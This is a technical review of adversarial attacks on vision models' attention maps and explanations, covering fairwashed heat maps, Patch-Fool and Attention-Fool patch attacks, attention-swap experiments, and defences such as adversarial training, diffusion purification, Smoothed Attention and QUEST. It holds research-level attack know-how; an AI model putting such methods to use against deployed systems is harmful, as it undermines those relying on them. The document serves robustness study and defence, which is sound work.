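The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ always stays within 0.01 of $x$, but its slope, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, ranges from −9 to 11. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.003 changes the value by less than 0.005 and the slope from 11 to about −9. A prediction depends on the value of a function like this, whereas a gradient-based heat map depends on its slope.

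Someone who controls the model can change the heat map without changing the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) assumes that real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. It proves that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slopes perpendicular to the surface. Suppose images had two pixels, and the second was always 0 in real images. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+100x_2$ would then agree on every real image, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). A heat map made from the second function's gradient would put nearly all the relevance on a pixel that never varies. A tester who receives a model from someone else therefore can't assume that a sensible-looking map reflects how the model makes predictions.

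The attacker can also change the prediction while holding the map in place. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked DenseCap in a similar way. DenseCap picks out regions of a photo and writes a caption for each. They optimized for the original regions with a false caption on every one. They tried five false captions on 1,000 photos each. In 99.65% of the 5,000 cases, at least one of the model's top five captions matched the false one.

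That success rate uses a lenient measure that accepts similar wording. Under exact matching, three of the five false captions were the top caption more than half the time. In one photo, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates but described all of them as "a window on a building". This shows that a model can locate an object correctly and still name it wrongly, but it is only an analogy for attention, because DenseCap's regions are boxes, not attention weights.

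Unlike heat maps, attention weights take part in the computation, but where they fall in the image can still be misleading. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calculates how much each first-layer attention head contributes to robustness in FARE, an image encoder trained to resist attacks. The paper uses Shapley values, which average a head's effect over different combinations of the other heads. The heads that contributed most put their weight on blank white regions, so anyone judging them by their maps alone would probably have thought they were broken.

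### Attacks on the output that also shift attention

Xu and colleagues also attacked two models that answer questions about photos. For each question, these models assign a weight to every region of the photo and base their answer on the weighted content. The attack's objective included only the false answer it aimed for and a limit on the size of the change to the photo. On 100 hand-picked cases, the attack produced the false answer every time with both models.

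Xu and colleagues show the attention maps for three photos. In one, both models originally attended to a stop sign. After the attack, they attended to a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign. The researchers conclude that the attack fooled both the attention and the classification component. The maps support the claim about attention, but they don't show whether the models would have answered correctly if their attention had stayed on the stop sign.

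Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, found a particularly striking example. Their classifier examines an image in several steps:

1. A modified ResNet-152 turns the image into a 28×28 grid, with a key and a value at each position.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, produces four queries.
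3. Each query gives a map of attention weights over the grid, and the model uses this map to take a weighted sum of the values.
4. The recurrent network updates its memory with the four results and produces new queries.
5. After up to 16 rounds, the model computes the class scores from the memory.

Zoran and colleagues attacked a 16-step version with ordinary PGD, aiming for the class "bloodhound". Some of the four heads kept attending to the main object, while others moved to a group of branches in the background. On close inspection, the branches in the attacked image faintly resemble a bloodhound. The attack had no attention term, so the output loss alone produced the shift.

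Zoran and colleagues take this as a hint that attention plays a crucial part in the attack. But the branches also supply dog-like content to any head that attends to them, so the values may have mattered as much as the attention weights. The shift in attention could also be partly a result of the developing error. The model's queries depend on its memory, so early evidence for a bloodhound may direct later queries toward more of it.

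The first step is a useful place to compare the clean and attacked maps, because any difference there must come from the keys. The model produces its first queries before it has any information about the image, so they are the same for every photo. From the second step on, the earlier content can also affect the queries.

This is one illustrated case, and Zoran and colleagues say that many of their adversarial images contain no recognisable structure. They also compared accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack that aimed at random classes, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. After adversarial training, the 16-step attention model was 38.70% accurate and an ordinary ResNet-152 was 29.5% accurate. With only two attention steps, accuracy was 33.97%. Attention therefore probably helped this model resist the attack, although its ResNet also had a finer output grid. The comparison can't show whether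 shifted attention caused the remaining errors.

### Swapping the attention weights

To test the cause, someone has to change the attention weights without changing anything else. No published study appears to have swapped attention weights between a clean image and an attacked one, so the following procedure is a proposal:

1. Attack the model with and without the attention term, using the same budget, steps, restarts and optimiser.
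2. Keep the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.
3. Run the model on each clean image and its attacked version, and save the attention weights from every head and layer.
4. Run the attacked image again, but overwrite its attention weights with the clean ones immediately after each softmax.
5. Run the clean image with the attacked weights in the same way.
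6. For each swap, record the prediction and the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score.

Step 1 measures how much the attention term adds to the attack, as Lovisotto and colleagues did in their controlled comparison. It doesn't establish how either attack works; the swaps are meant to do that.

| Attacked image with clean weights | Clean image with attacked weights | Interpretation |
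|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The changed weights are enough for the error, and the changed content alone is not |
| Correct | Correct | The error needs both changes |
| Wrong | Correct | The changed content is enough by itself |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either change is enough by itself |

A model with one head and two tokens shows how an error can need both. On the clean image, the class token gives 0.9 of its weight to the object and 0.1 to the background. The object's value adds 4 to the margin and the background's adds 0, so the margin is 3.6. The attacker rewrites the background patch. It now receives 0.8 of the weight, and its value contributes −3. The margin becomes

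$$0.2\times4+0.8\times(-3)=-1.6$$

and the prediction is wrong. With the clean weights restored, the attacked image has a margin of 3.3. The clean image with the attacked weights has a margin of 0.8. Both are positive, so neither change causes the error without the other.

The margin fell by 5.2 in total. Changing only the weights lowers it by 2.8, and changing only the content lowers it by 0.3. The remaining 2.1 comes from giving more weight to content that has also become harmful. Restoring the clean weights recovers 94% of the lost margin, and restoring the clean content recovers 46%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both include the 2.1 that depends on the two changes together, so attention can't be assigned a fixed percentage of the error.

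If the attention weights in every layer are overwritten, the attack can affect the output only through the tokens' content. Overwriting one layer at a time can show where the changed weights matter, but the result is harder to interpret. The weights in layer 8, for example, may have changed only because layer 7 passed on different content.

A swap can also cause errors itself, because it combines weights and content that would not normally occur together. To check for this, a tester can take the replacement weights from the same photo with either random noise of the same size or a harmless patch in the same place. If these weights also make the model misclassify many clean images, errors in step 5 are weak evidence about the attack.

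The small gradient through the attention weights suggests that PGD noise works mainly through the values. If so, restoring the clean attention weights should correct few of the errors PGD causes. It should correct more of the errors caused by an attack that targets attention scores. If it corrects the same share for both attacks, the attention term may have made the attack stronger without changing how it works.

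These checks don't apply to an attack on a relevance heat map, because there is nothing in the model to overwrite. A tester can only compare attack objectives at the same budget.

### Published swaps of tokens

Researchers have swapped other internal quantities between images, a method called activation patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it in both directions to a vision transformer that counts objects. The model correctly predicts 2 for an image of a small square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image of only the square. Replacing the square's token in the middle layers of the two-object run with the one from the one-object run changes the prediction from 2 to 1.

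The square is in both images, so its token must carry information about more than the square. Swapping a token in the middle of a network can therefore change much more than the content of one patch. The experiment used only unattacked, ordinary images.

Lovisotto and colleagues ran the closest test on attacked images by restoring the clean version of the targeted token in DETR. On the ResNet-101 version, this undid most of the damage from attacks using the combined output and attention loss, but little of the damage from attacks using the output loss alone. The same was true of the other three versions. The table gives mAP with a 64×64 patch, and "dilated" marks models whose backbone produces a finer grid.

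| DETR version | Clean | Output loss | Output loss, token restored | Output and attention loss | Output and attention loss, token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 38.96 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.25 | 17.67 | 17.51 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.74 | 34.71 | 35.67 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

On these three models, restoring one token recovers at least 96% of the mAP lost to the combined attack, but at most 22% of the mAP lost to the output-loss attack. The patch affects several tokens because the backbone mixes neighbouring pixels, and the output-loss attack evidently uses tokens other than the restored one.

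The difference doesn't depend on how much damage the attacks do. With a 48×48 patch on the ResNet-50 version, attacking with the output loss alone lowers the score to 42.08 mAP, and attacking with the attention loss alone lowers it to 42.19. After the token swap, the scores are 43.61 and 53.27, the second slightly above the clean score. Two attacks with the same budget and almost the same effect on mAP can therefore work in different ways.

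Lovisotto and colleagues also warn that a map of the last layer may not show an attack on attention, because the attack can target any layer. On DeiT-B, some of their patches caused errors with only minor changes to that map.

The DETR test restores the token's key and value together, so it does not show whether attention weights caused the missed detections. A tester could separate the two effects in the first encoder layer by restoring only the attention scores the token receives in one run and only its value in another.

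## Whether training on pixel noise protects against attention attacks

A defender may not need to know whether an attack works through the attention weights or the values. In adversarial training, the most common defence against pixel noise, the trainer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. How much this should help against an attention-based attack depends first on the attack's budget.

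### The min-max problem

With $\theta$ for the model's learned weights and $\delta$ for the noise, adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst noise within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images, averaged over the training set. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner part:

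1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on the current model to find noise that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Make new noise for the next batch, because the model has changed.

The inner maximum is taken over every image within the noise budget, including any that an attention-based attack could find. If training could find and lower the true maximum for every image, attention-based noise within the same budget would fail just as PGD does. In practice, PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and only on the training images, so an attack with a different objective may still find errors. The formula gives no guarantee against a patch whose pixels can be changed freely, because such changes fall outside the noise budget.

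Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient calculations for the noise and one more for the weights. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single step, usually from a random starting point, so it needs only two. But the single step can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model withstands the one-step attack but fails against multi-step attacks within the same noise budget. This can happen if the loss is low where the single step ends but high at points along the way. Croce and Hein saw this in two convolutional networks when they used one step without a random start, and fixed it by using two or three steps. Aldahdooh and colleagues mention an earlier report of the same failure in vision transformers.

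### Patch-Fool on trained models

Fu and colleagues applied fast adversarial training to DeiT-Ti, their smallest transformer, and to ResNet-18. They then attacked each model with PGD and with Patch-Fool, which rewrites whole patches without limiting how much they change. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training budget | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
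| DeiT-Ti | None | 72.02 | 0.08 | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| DeiT-Ti | 2/255 | 67.43 | 40.06 | 19.75 | 5.85 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-Ti | 4/255 | 66.35 | 41.83 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 71.78 | 0 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 60.13 | 37.18 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 2.69 |

After training on pixel noise at 4/255, DeiT-Ti keeps 63% of its clean accuracy under PGD, 34% under one attacked patch and 1% under four. ResNet-18 keeps 62%, 39% and 4%. The training therefore partly protects both models against one attacked patch, but gives almost no protection against four.

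Fu and colleagues conclude that DeiT-Ti is still more vulnerable than ResNet-18. With one patch, though, the models' accuracies are only a point apart, which is about the sampling error of either figure if this test used the same 2,500 images as their main tests. Training nearly closed the one-patch gap, raising DeiT-Ti's accuracy by 18.5 points and ResNet-18's by 10.8. The transformer is clearly weaker only with two or more patches.

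They also report that a larger training budget helps more against PGD than against Patch-Fool. That holds for the step from no adversarial training to 2/255, but going from 2/255 to 4/255 adds only 1.8 points under PGD and 2.7 under Patch-Fool with one patch.

The two attacks differ in how much they can change each pixel, as well as in their objective. The PGD noise is half as strong as the noise the 4/255 models trained on, while the patch attack can set its pixels to any value. A fair reading is that the models do well against changes within the limit they trained on and badly against much larger ones, which would be unsurprising even if attention played no part.

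Attention may have played very little part in these results. The figures for the untrained DeiT-Ti (4.01%, 0.12% and 0%) are identical to those Fu and colleagues report elsewhere for an attack that uses attention only to choose the patch and optimises only the classification loss. The test on trained models may well have left out the attention term too. If so, it measures protection against patches rather than against attention-based attacks.

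### The same models under other budgets

Croce and Hein ran the plain patch attack that would help to interpret those results. They attacked models trained against ℓ∞ noise of 4/255, using that limit and several others, and always targeted the model's output. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 come from the same earlier group. XCiT-S is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens, and mixes neighbouring patches with convolutions. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet images.

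| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | ℓ2 noise, length 2 | 100 pixels | One 16×16 patch | Frame, 2 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |

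Without adversarial training, the same kind of patch left DeiT-S with 0.0% accuracy, XCiT-S with 4.1% and ResNet-50 with 1.2%. After training, DeiT-S kept about 32% of its clean accuracy under one patch, close to the 34% that DeiT-Ti kept under Patch-Fool. The models and attacks differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. The DeiT-S result does show that a plain patch attack with no attention term can remove most of a model's accuracy even after adversarial training.

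Here the trained transformer withstands a patch better than the trained ResNet-50, by 6.9 points, whereas Fu and colleagues found the reverse with smaller models. Croce and Hein's attack also searches more thoroughly. It tries all 196 patches on the token grid and another 169 that straddle four tokens, each for 20 steps, then keeps the best fifth of each kind and continues with those for 480 steps.

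The harder search matters because weak attacks make models look more robust than they are, whether or not the models were trained on pixel noise. On ordinary models, it reduced accuracy to zero for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50, compared with the 6.25% and 24.00% that Fu and colleagues reported, though on different test images. Croce and Hein also attacked an ordinary DeiT-B with a patch fixed in the top-left corner, where Attention-Fool's best result had been 13.1% accuracy. They reduced accuracy to 0% by using Auto-PGD on the margin between the highest wrong score and the correct one. A better search on the output can therefore beat an attention term, and the 22.48% for the trained DeiT-Ti is probably too high.

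The patch's position seems to matter more after adversarial training. In adversarially trained models, patches raised the loss most when they covered the features that identify the object, while ordinary models showed no such pattern. A tester who places the patch at random or always in a corner could therefore overestimate an adversarially trained model's robustness, even if that placement made little difference when testing an ordinary transformer.

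### Why noise training carries over only in part

A linear model shows what training on noise leaves open. Suppose the margin of the correct class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Noise of up to ε per value can lower it by at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights on the pixel values. A patch whose values can change by up to 1 lowers the margin by at most the sum of $|w_i|$ inside the patch.

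Suppose two such models each have weights whose absolute values sum to 100, and a clean margin of 3. Noise of 4/255 can lower either margin by at most 1.57, so both still classify the image correctly. The first model spreads its weights evenly over 196 patches, so changing one patch can lower its margin by only 0.51. The second places a fifth of the total on a single patch, and changing that patch can lower its margin by 20. Training against noise penalises both models equally. It reduces the total weight, which helps somewhat against patch attacks, but doesn't stop the model from relying heavily on one region.

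The ℓ2 column has a similar explanation, because an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change. A change with an ℓ2 length of 2 can reach 18/255 per value within one patch. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are about equally robust to the noise they trained on, but under the ℓ2 attack DeiT-S keeps 40.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 15.6%. A tester can't infer even the ranking of models in one column from another, because ConvNeXt-T is the most robust under ℓ∞ noise but well behind both transformers under ℓ2 noise.

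The transformers' advantage here may not come from self-attention. In a shorter training run, Croce and Hein changed only the first layer of a ResNet-50, so that it processed separate patches instead of overlapping regions. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ noise hardly changed (28.1% to 27.4%). They conjecture that splitting the image into patches reduces the number of dimensions and so makes the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets more alike. The modified ResNet-50 in the table includes this change and two others, but its accuracy under the patch attack is only about a percentage point higher than that of a ResNet-50 the same group retrained.

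### An attention loss within a noise budget

The cleanest test of whether noise training protects against an attention objective comes from convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 using either the output loss alone or their attention loss, which combines the output loss with a term that targets a relevance heat map. They kept the budget and the use of scaled copies the same for both, then tested the images on networks with and without adversarial training. The table gives error rates in percent.

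| Network | Training | Output loss (PGD) | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Adversarial | 31.5 | 53.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 48.7 | 64.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarial | 26.1 | 44.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks | Adversarial | 18.2 | 18.7 |

For Inception-v3, adversarial training lowers the error rate by 21.5 points under the output loss but only 12.4 under the attention loss, a large difference compared with the variation across the five repeats. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the reductions are 22.6 and 20.6 points, which are too close to tell apart. So the training protects against an attention loss under a noise budget, though sometimes less well than against the output loss, and the attention loss remains the stronger attack on both networks.

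The ResNeXt shows almost no difference between the two attacks. Most of its errors may be unrelated to either attack, because it misclassifies 32.20% of clean ImageNet images. All three results are for transfer attacks, so they don't show how well the trained networks would do against an attacker who could use those networks' gradients. The results also don't involve self-attention.

DAmageNet, the fixed set of images that Chen and colleagues made on VGG19 with this loss, gives a broader but less controlled picture.

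| Network | Clean error (%) | DAmageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.52 | 89.84 |
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 22.86 | 82.23 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble of 3 | 24.12 | 80.72 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble of 4 | 24.45 | 79.26 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 24.60 | 88.09 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial | 20.03 | 76.42 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | 20.35 | 70.70 |
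| ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks | 32.20 | 35.40 |

"Ensemble" here means adversarial training that also uses adversarial images from other models. All five adversarially trained Inception-type networks still get more than 70% of the images wrong under attack. If the images that Inception-v3 misclassified before the attack stayed wrong, the attack fooled the ordinary version on about 87% of the rest and the adversarially trained version on about 77%.

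The denoising ResNeXt loses only 3.2 points. Its blocks filter the feature maps inside the network, but they may not be the reason for the small loss, because the network also differs from the Inception networks in architecture and probably in the strength of the attack it was trained against. Either way, it is a counterexample to the idea that adversarially trained networks generally fail on attention-based noise.

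The noise in DAmageNet is also large, at about seven grey levels, so a typical image lies well outside a training budget of 4/255. A model trained at that budget could fail on DAmageNet simply because the noise is too large.

### What training does to attention

Croce and Hein compared the class token's attention in the last layer of DeiT-S before and after adversarial training. In the ordinary model, most heads attend to a few scattered patches, and the heads resemble each other. In the adversarially trained model, attention falls on the object, and different heads attend to different parts of it. XCiT-S changes in a similar way. When the lengths of its keys are mapped onto the image, a few patches at apparently random positions stand out in the ordinary model but not in the adversarially trained one.

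The maps are easier to interpret, but that doesn't make them harder to attack. Croce and Hein showed examples but didn't measure the change or run an attack on attention scores. Someone could test this by applying Attention-Fool's loss to the trained DeiT-S and measuring how much attention the patch receives and how many predictions change.

*PatchGuard* (2025), which uses vision transformers to find anomalies in images, sorts brain scans into five groups by how many tokens the last layer attends to. It finds that both ordinary and adversarially trained models are less vulnerable on the groups with more widely spread attention, and that the adversarially trained model spreads its attention more. *PatchGuard* also argues mathematically that very concentrated attention makes a self-attention layer easier to attack.

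The argument works best for an attacker who can change only a few tokens. If a query puts all its weight on one token, changing that token's value by 1 changes the output by 1, but only by 1/196 if the weight is spread evenly over 196 tokens. An attacker with whole-image noise can still move the output by 1 by changing all 196 values at once. A patch attacker can undo the spread by raising the token's attention score. The correlation between spread and robustness also doesn't prove that spread is the cause, since scans with widely spread attention may be easier to judge for other reasons.

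### Training on patches, attention and several budgets

A trainer who expects both noise and patches can include both in the inner maximum. With $S_1$ for the noise budget and $S_2$ for the patch budget, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k\in\{1,2\}}\;\max_{\delta\in S_k} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If noise raises the loss on an image to 1.2 and a patch raises it to 3.0, this version trains on the patch. Another version averages the two losses, so the model always trains on both. Neither version covers a budget outside the list, and each extra budget adds another attack to every training step.

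Attention could guide the search for a harmful patch, either by choosing its position or through an extra term in the attack's objective. The training loss could stay the same, because the goal is still correct predictions. Using attention would be worthwhile only if it found errors that an equally long search using only the output loss missed. Patch-Fool's 250 steps per image would need about 125 times as many gradient calculations as fast adversarial training, so a practical version would have to use far fewer steps and might then find weaker patches.

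According to *DiffPAD* (2024), models trained on patches usually resist the patch attacks they saw in training but do worse against new ones. A convincing test would therefore be to train one model on plain patches and attack it with Attention-Fool, then train another on Attention-Fool patches and attack it with plain ones, using the same patch size and number of steps.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an adversarially trained transformer against Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool or a similar attack. The nearest recent results are for models without adversarial training. *Vision Transformers* reports results for patches trained on the target transformers with a technique taken from attacks on convolutional networks. These patches succeeded 99.97% of the time against a model pretrained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and 65.17% of the time against one pretrained with its successor,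 DINOv3. For two versions of ViT-B/16, the rates were 66.40% after pretraining on standard ImageNet and 40.04% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k. A test of adversarial training would therefore have to keep the pretraining fixed, because differences between starting models could easily hide the effect.

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, try to gain robustness from the architecture instead. In each block, their model processes only the tokens that a small module selects and passes the others on unchanged. They report an average improvement of 27% over DeiT across 12 adversarial attacks on a 100-class version of ImageNet, without adversarial training. The selection is a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient. An attack that doesn't account for this could stall, so the result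 needs to be tested with an adaptive attack that also targets the selection.

### Cleaning the image first

A defender can try to remove the attack from the image instead of retraining the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, total variation minimisation produces a similar but smoother image, and random smoothing classifies many noisy copies and combines the answers. Chen and colleagues tested these defences on the same pairs of attacks as before, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives error rates in percent on two ordinary networks.

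| Cleaning | DenseNet-121, output loss | DenseNet-121, attention loss | Inception-v3, output loss | Inception-v3, attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 90.5 | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| JPEG | 65.1 | 81.0 | 44.8 | 62.3 |
| Total variation | 69.7 | 83.7 | 48.3 | 64.1 |
| Random smoothing | 60.0 | 63.4 | 32.6 | 37.5 |

JPEG compression lowers DenseNet-121's error rate by 16.1 points under the output loss and 9.5 under the attention loss. It helps more against the output loss on six of the seven ordinary networks other than the surrogate. This difference could arise even if attention-based noise is no harder to remove, because a stronger attack may push an image so far past the point where the prediction changes that removing some of the noise doesn't restore the correct answer.

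Random smoothing nearly removes the difference between the two attacks, but its effect is hard to judge without error rates on smoothed clean images. Smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and some networks classify such noisy images poorly. It raises the adversarially trained Inception-v3's error rate under the output-loss attack from 31.5% to 96.2%. JPEG compression doesn't clearly help that network either, with error rates of 34.3% under the output-loss attack and 52.7% under the attention-loss attack. On DAmageNet, JPEG compression lowers the error rates of the 13 ordinary networks by at most 3.1 percentage points.

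Cleaning also works differently across architectures. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that, against pixel noise, plain vision transformers gained little from methods that mainly remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression and a 3×3 median filter, while transformers with convolutional or similar local components gained more. A cleaning step that works on a ResNet may therefore do little for a ViT, even against pixel noise.

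The median filter isn't suited to patches in any case. It replaces each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood, and for 196 of the 256 pixels in a 16×16 patch, that neighbourhood lies entirely inside the patch. The filter can blur the attacker's pattern there, but it has no original pixels from which to restore the image.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning can also plan for it. If the cleaning step has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a simple approximation when calculating gradients. If the step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that these two techniques easily defeat such defences. Chen and colleagues' attacks used neither, so a defender could expect the error rates they report only from an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning.

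Diffusion purification is a more powerful way to clean an image. The defender adds random noise, then rebuilds a natural-looking picture with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. The added noise should hide the attacker's pattern but leave enough of the image to rebuild. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard version of this defence, and reports that adaptive attacks can break it by following gradients through the whole denoising process. These attacks handle the process in segments to limit memory use.

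Purifiers have improved against such attacks, though robust accuracy can still be low. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that its one-step method raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under an adaptive noise attack from 16.6% to 34.1%. Accuracy reached 53.9% with Swin-B, a larger version of Swin-T. The method takes 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image, fast enough for some uses where ordinary diffusion purification is too slow.

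Attacks outside the noise budget are harder to purify. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) considers attackers who generate the whole adversarial image with a diffusion model. If the defender purifies with that same model, it already treats the image as natural and corrects little. The paper's defense therefore blurs the image and restores it with a different kind of diffusion model. This does about 10% better on average than an earlier purifier.

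Patches cause a different problem, because noise strong enough to hide a patch whose pixels can take any value would also destroy much of the photo. *DiffPAD* notes that purifiers designed for small, bounded noise may work poorly against patches. It also uses a diffusion model, but locates the patch first so it can leave the rest of the image largely intact.

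## Whether defences built for attention or patches stop pixel noise

There's little reason to expect defences built for patches to stop pixel noise. They assume that most of the image is intact, so the model can still answer correctly if it ignores or removes the altered part. Noise over the whole image breaks this assumption. Adversarial training, by contrast, prepares a model for an attacker who changes every pixel a little. Few published tests check whether patch defences stop noise, because researchers usually test them only on patches.

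### Smoothing the attention weights

Gu and colleagues arrived at their defence by comparing adversarial patches with natural damage. They applied 15 standard image corruptions, at the highest severity, to random patches of photos. Separately, they extended their one-patch attack on matched DeiT and ResNet models to as many as four patches. The table shows the percentage of photos each model misclassified, out of those that both models in the pair had originally classified correctly.

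| Model | 32 corrupted patches | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-Ti | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |

One adversarial patch harms DeiT-S more than natural corruption of the whole image does. Gu and colleagues attribute both effects to attention, because their rollout maps show little weight on corrupted patches and a lot on adversarial ones. Results from two other architectures fit this explanation. Mixer cuts the image into patches but has no self-attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31.36% of images, about the same rate as ResNet-50. Swin, which uses local attention windows, also did about as well as the convolutional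 networks. Both architectures differ from DeiT in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Their defence, Smoothed Attention, divides the attention scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/T}}$$

Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three ordinary tokens and 6 for the attacker's patch. At a softmax temperature of $T=1$, the patch gets 97% of the attention weight. It gets 79% at $T=2$ and 53% at $T=4$. At $T=2$, the attacker can get back to 97% by raising the patch's score to about 10.5. Raising the temperature therefore works as a defence only if the attacker can't raise the score that far by changing the patch's pixels.

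Gu and colleagues report that smoothing at several temperatures makes ViT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely lowers clean accuracy, but they show these results only in a chart. Smoothing also helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but made little difference to Swin. All of these tests used patches optimised on the output loss. An attack on the attention scores would be a harder test because it directly targets the values that the temperature scales.

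The paper reports results under whole-image noise for the ordinary models but not for Smoothed Attention. The test limited pixel changes to 8/255 and enlarged the attacked square from one patch to the entire image. DeiT-S got 4.1% of images wrong with a 16×16 square, 38.7% with 32×32, and 100% with 112×112 or more. All four ordinary models misclassified every image when the noise covered the whole picture.

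Gu and colleagues argue that smoothing attention keeps a token's output closer to its clean value, which makes sense when one patch has captured nearly all the attention. There is little reason to expect smoothing to help when noise changes every token's content but barely changes the attention weights, because spreading the weights only mixes the altered content in different proportions. Sun and colleagues nevertheless list a temperature-based defence by Gu and colleagues among those for whole-image noise. That list could easily lead readers to think Smoothed Attention has been shown to work against such noise, but nobody has published that result.

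### Fixing the length of the keys

QUEST, by Govindarajan and colleagues, also limits how much attention one token can attract, by fixing every key at length 1. It drops the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ as well, so each attention score is the query's length times the cosine of the angle between query and key. The query's length still controls how sharply its attention is concentrated.

QUEST was originally designed to make training stable and reduce a model's reliance on a few parts of an object. In one photo of several macaws, a standard model misclassified the photo when noise covered the birds it relied on, even though others were still visible. The QUEST model still classified it correctly.

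The adversarial tests used only whole-image noise. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models with different attention formulas. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack had a limit of 1/255. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the effect of random changes, had a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, standard | 72.50 | 54.23 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
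| ViT-Tiny, QUEST | 73.33 | 56.90 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
| ViT-S, standard | 79.6 | 65.90 | 54.47 | – | 38.22 |
| ViT-S, QUEST | 80.2 | 67.02 | 57.51 | – | 40.98 |

On ViT-Tiny, QUEST raises accuracy by 0.72 points under AutoAttack and 0.83 points without an attack, so the gain under attack may come from a slightly better classifier. On ViT-S, it raises accuracy by 2.76 points under AutoAttack but only 0.6 points without an attack, which is better evidence of added robustness.

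The largest gain on ViT-Tiny, 3.53 points under SPSA, is the least informative. SPSA's limit of 0.1 includes every change that AutoAttack's limit of 1/255 allows, so an effective attack at 0.1 would leave accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's 26.57%. SPSA left it at 47.17%, so it must have missed most of the errors it could have caused. PGD also left accuracy about 17 points higher than AutoAttack did at the same limit, so only the AutoAttack results are worth relying on.

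Govindarajan and colleagues also combined QUEST with elliptical attention, an earlier design that weights feature dimensions differently. On ViT-Tiny, the combination kept 28.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 27.35% for elliptical attention alone. They didn't test any version against patches or attacks with an attention objective, even though giving keys equal length seems better suited to stopping a patch from drawing attention than to stopping noise.

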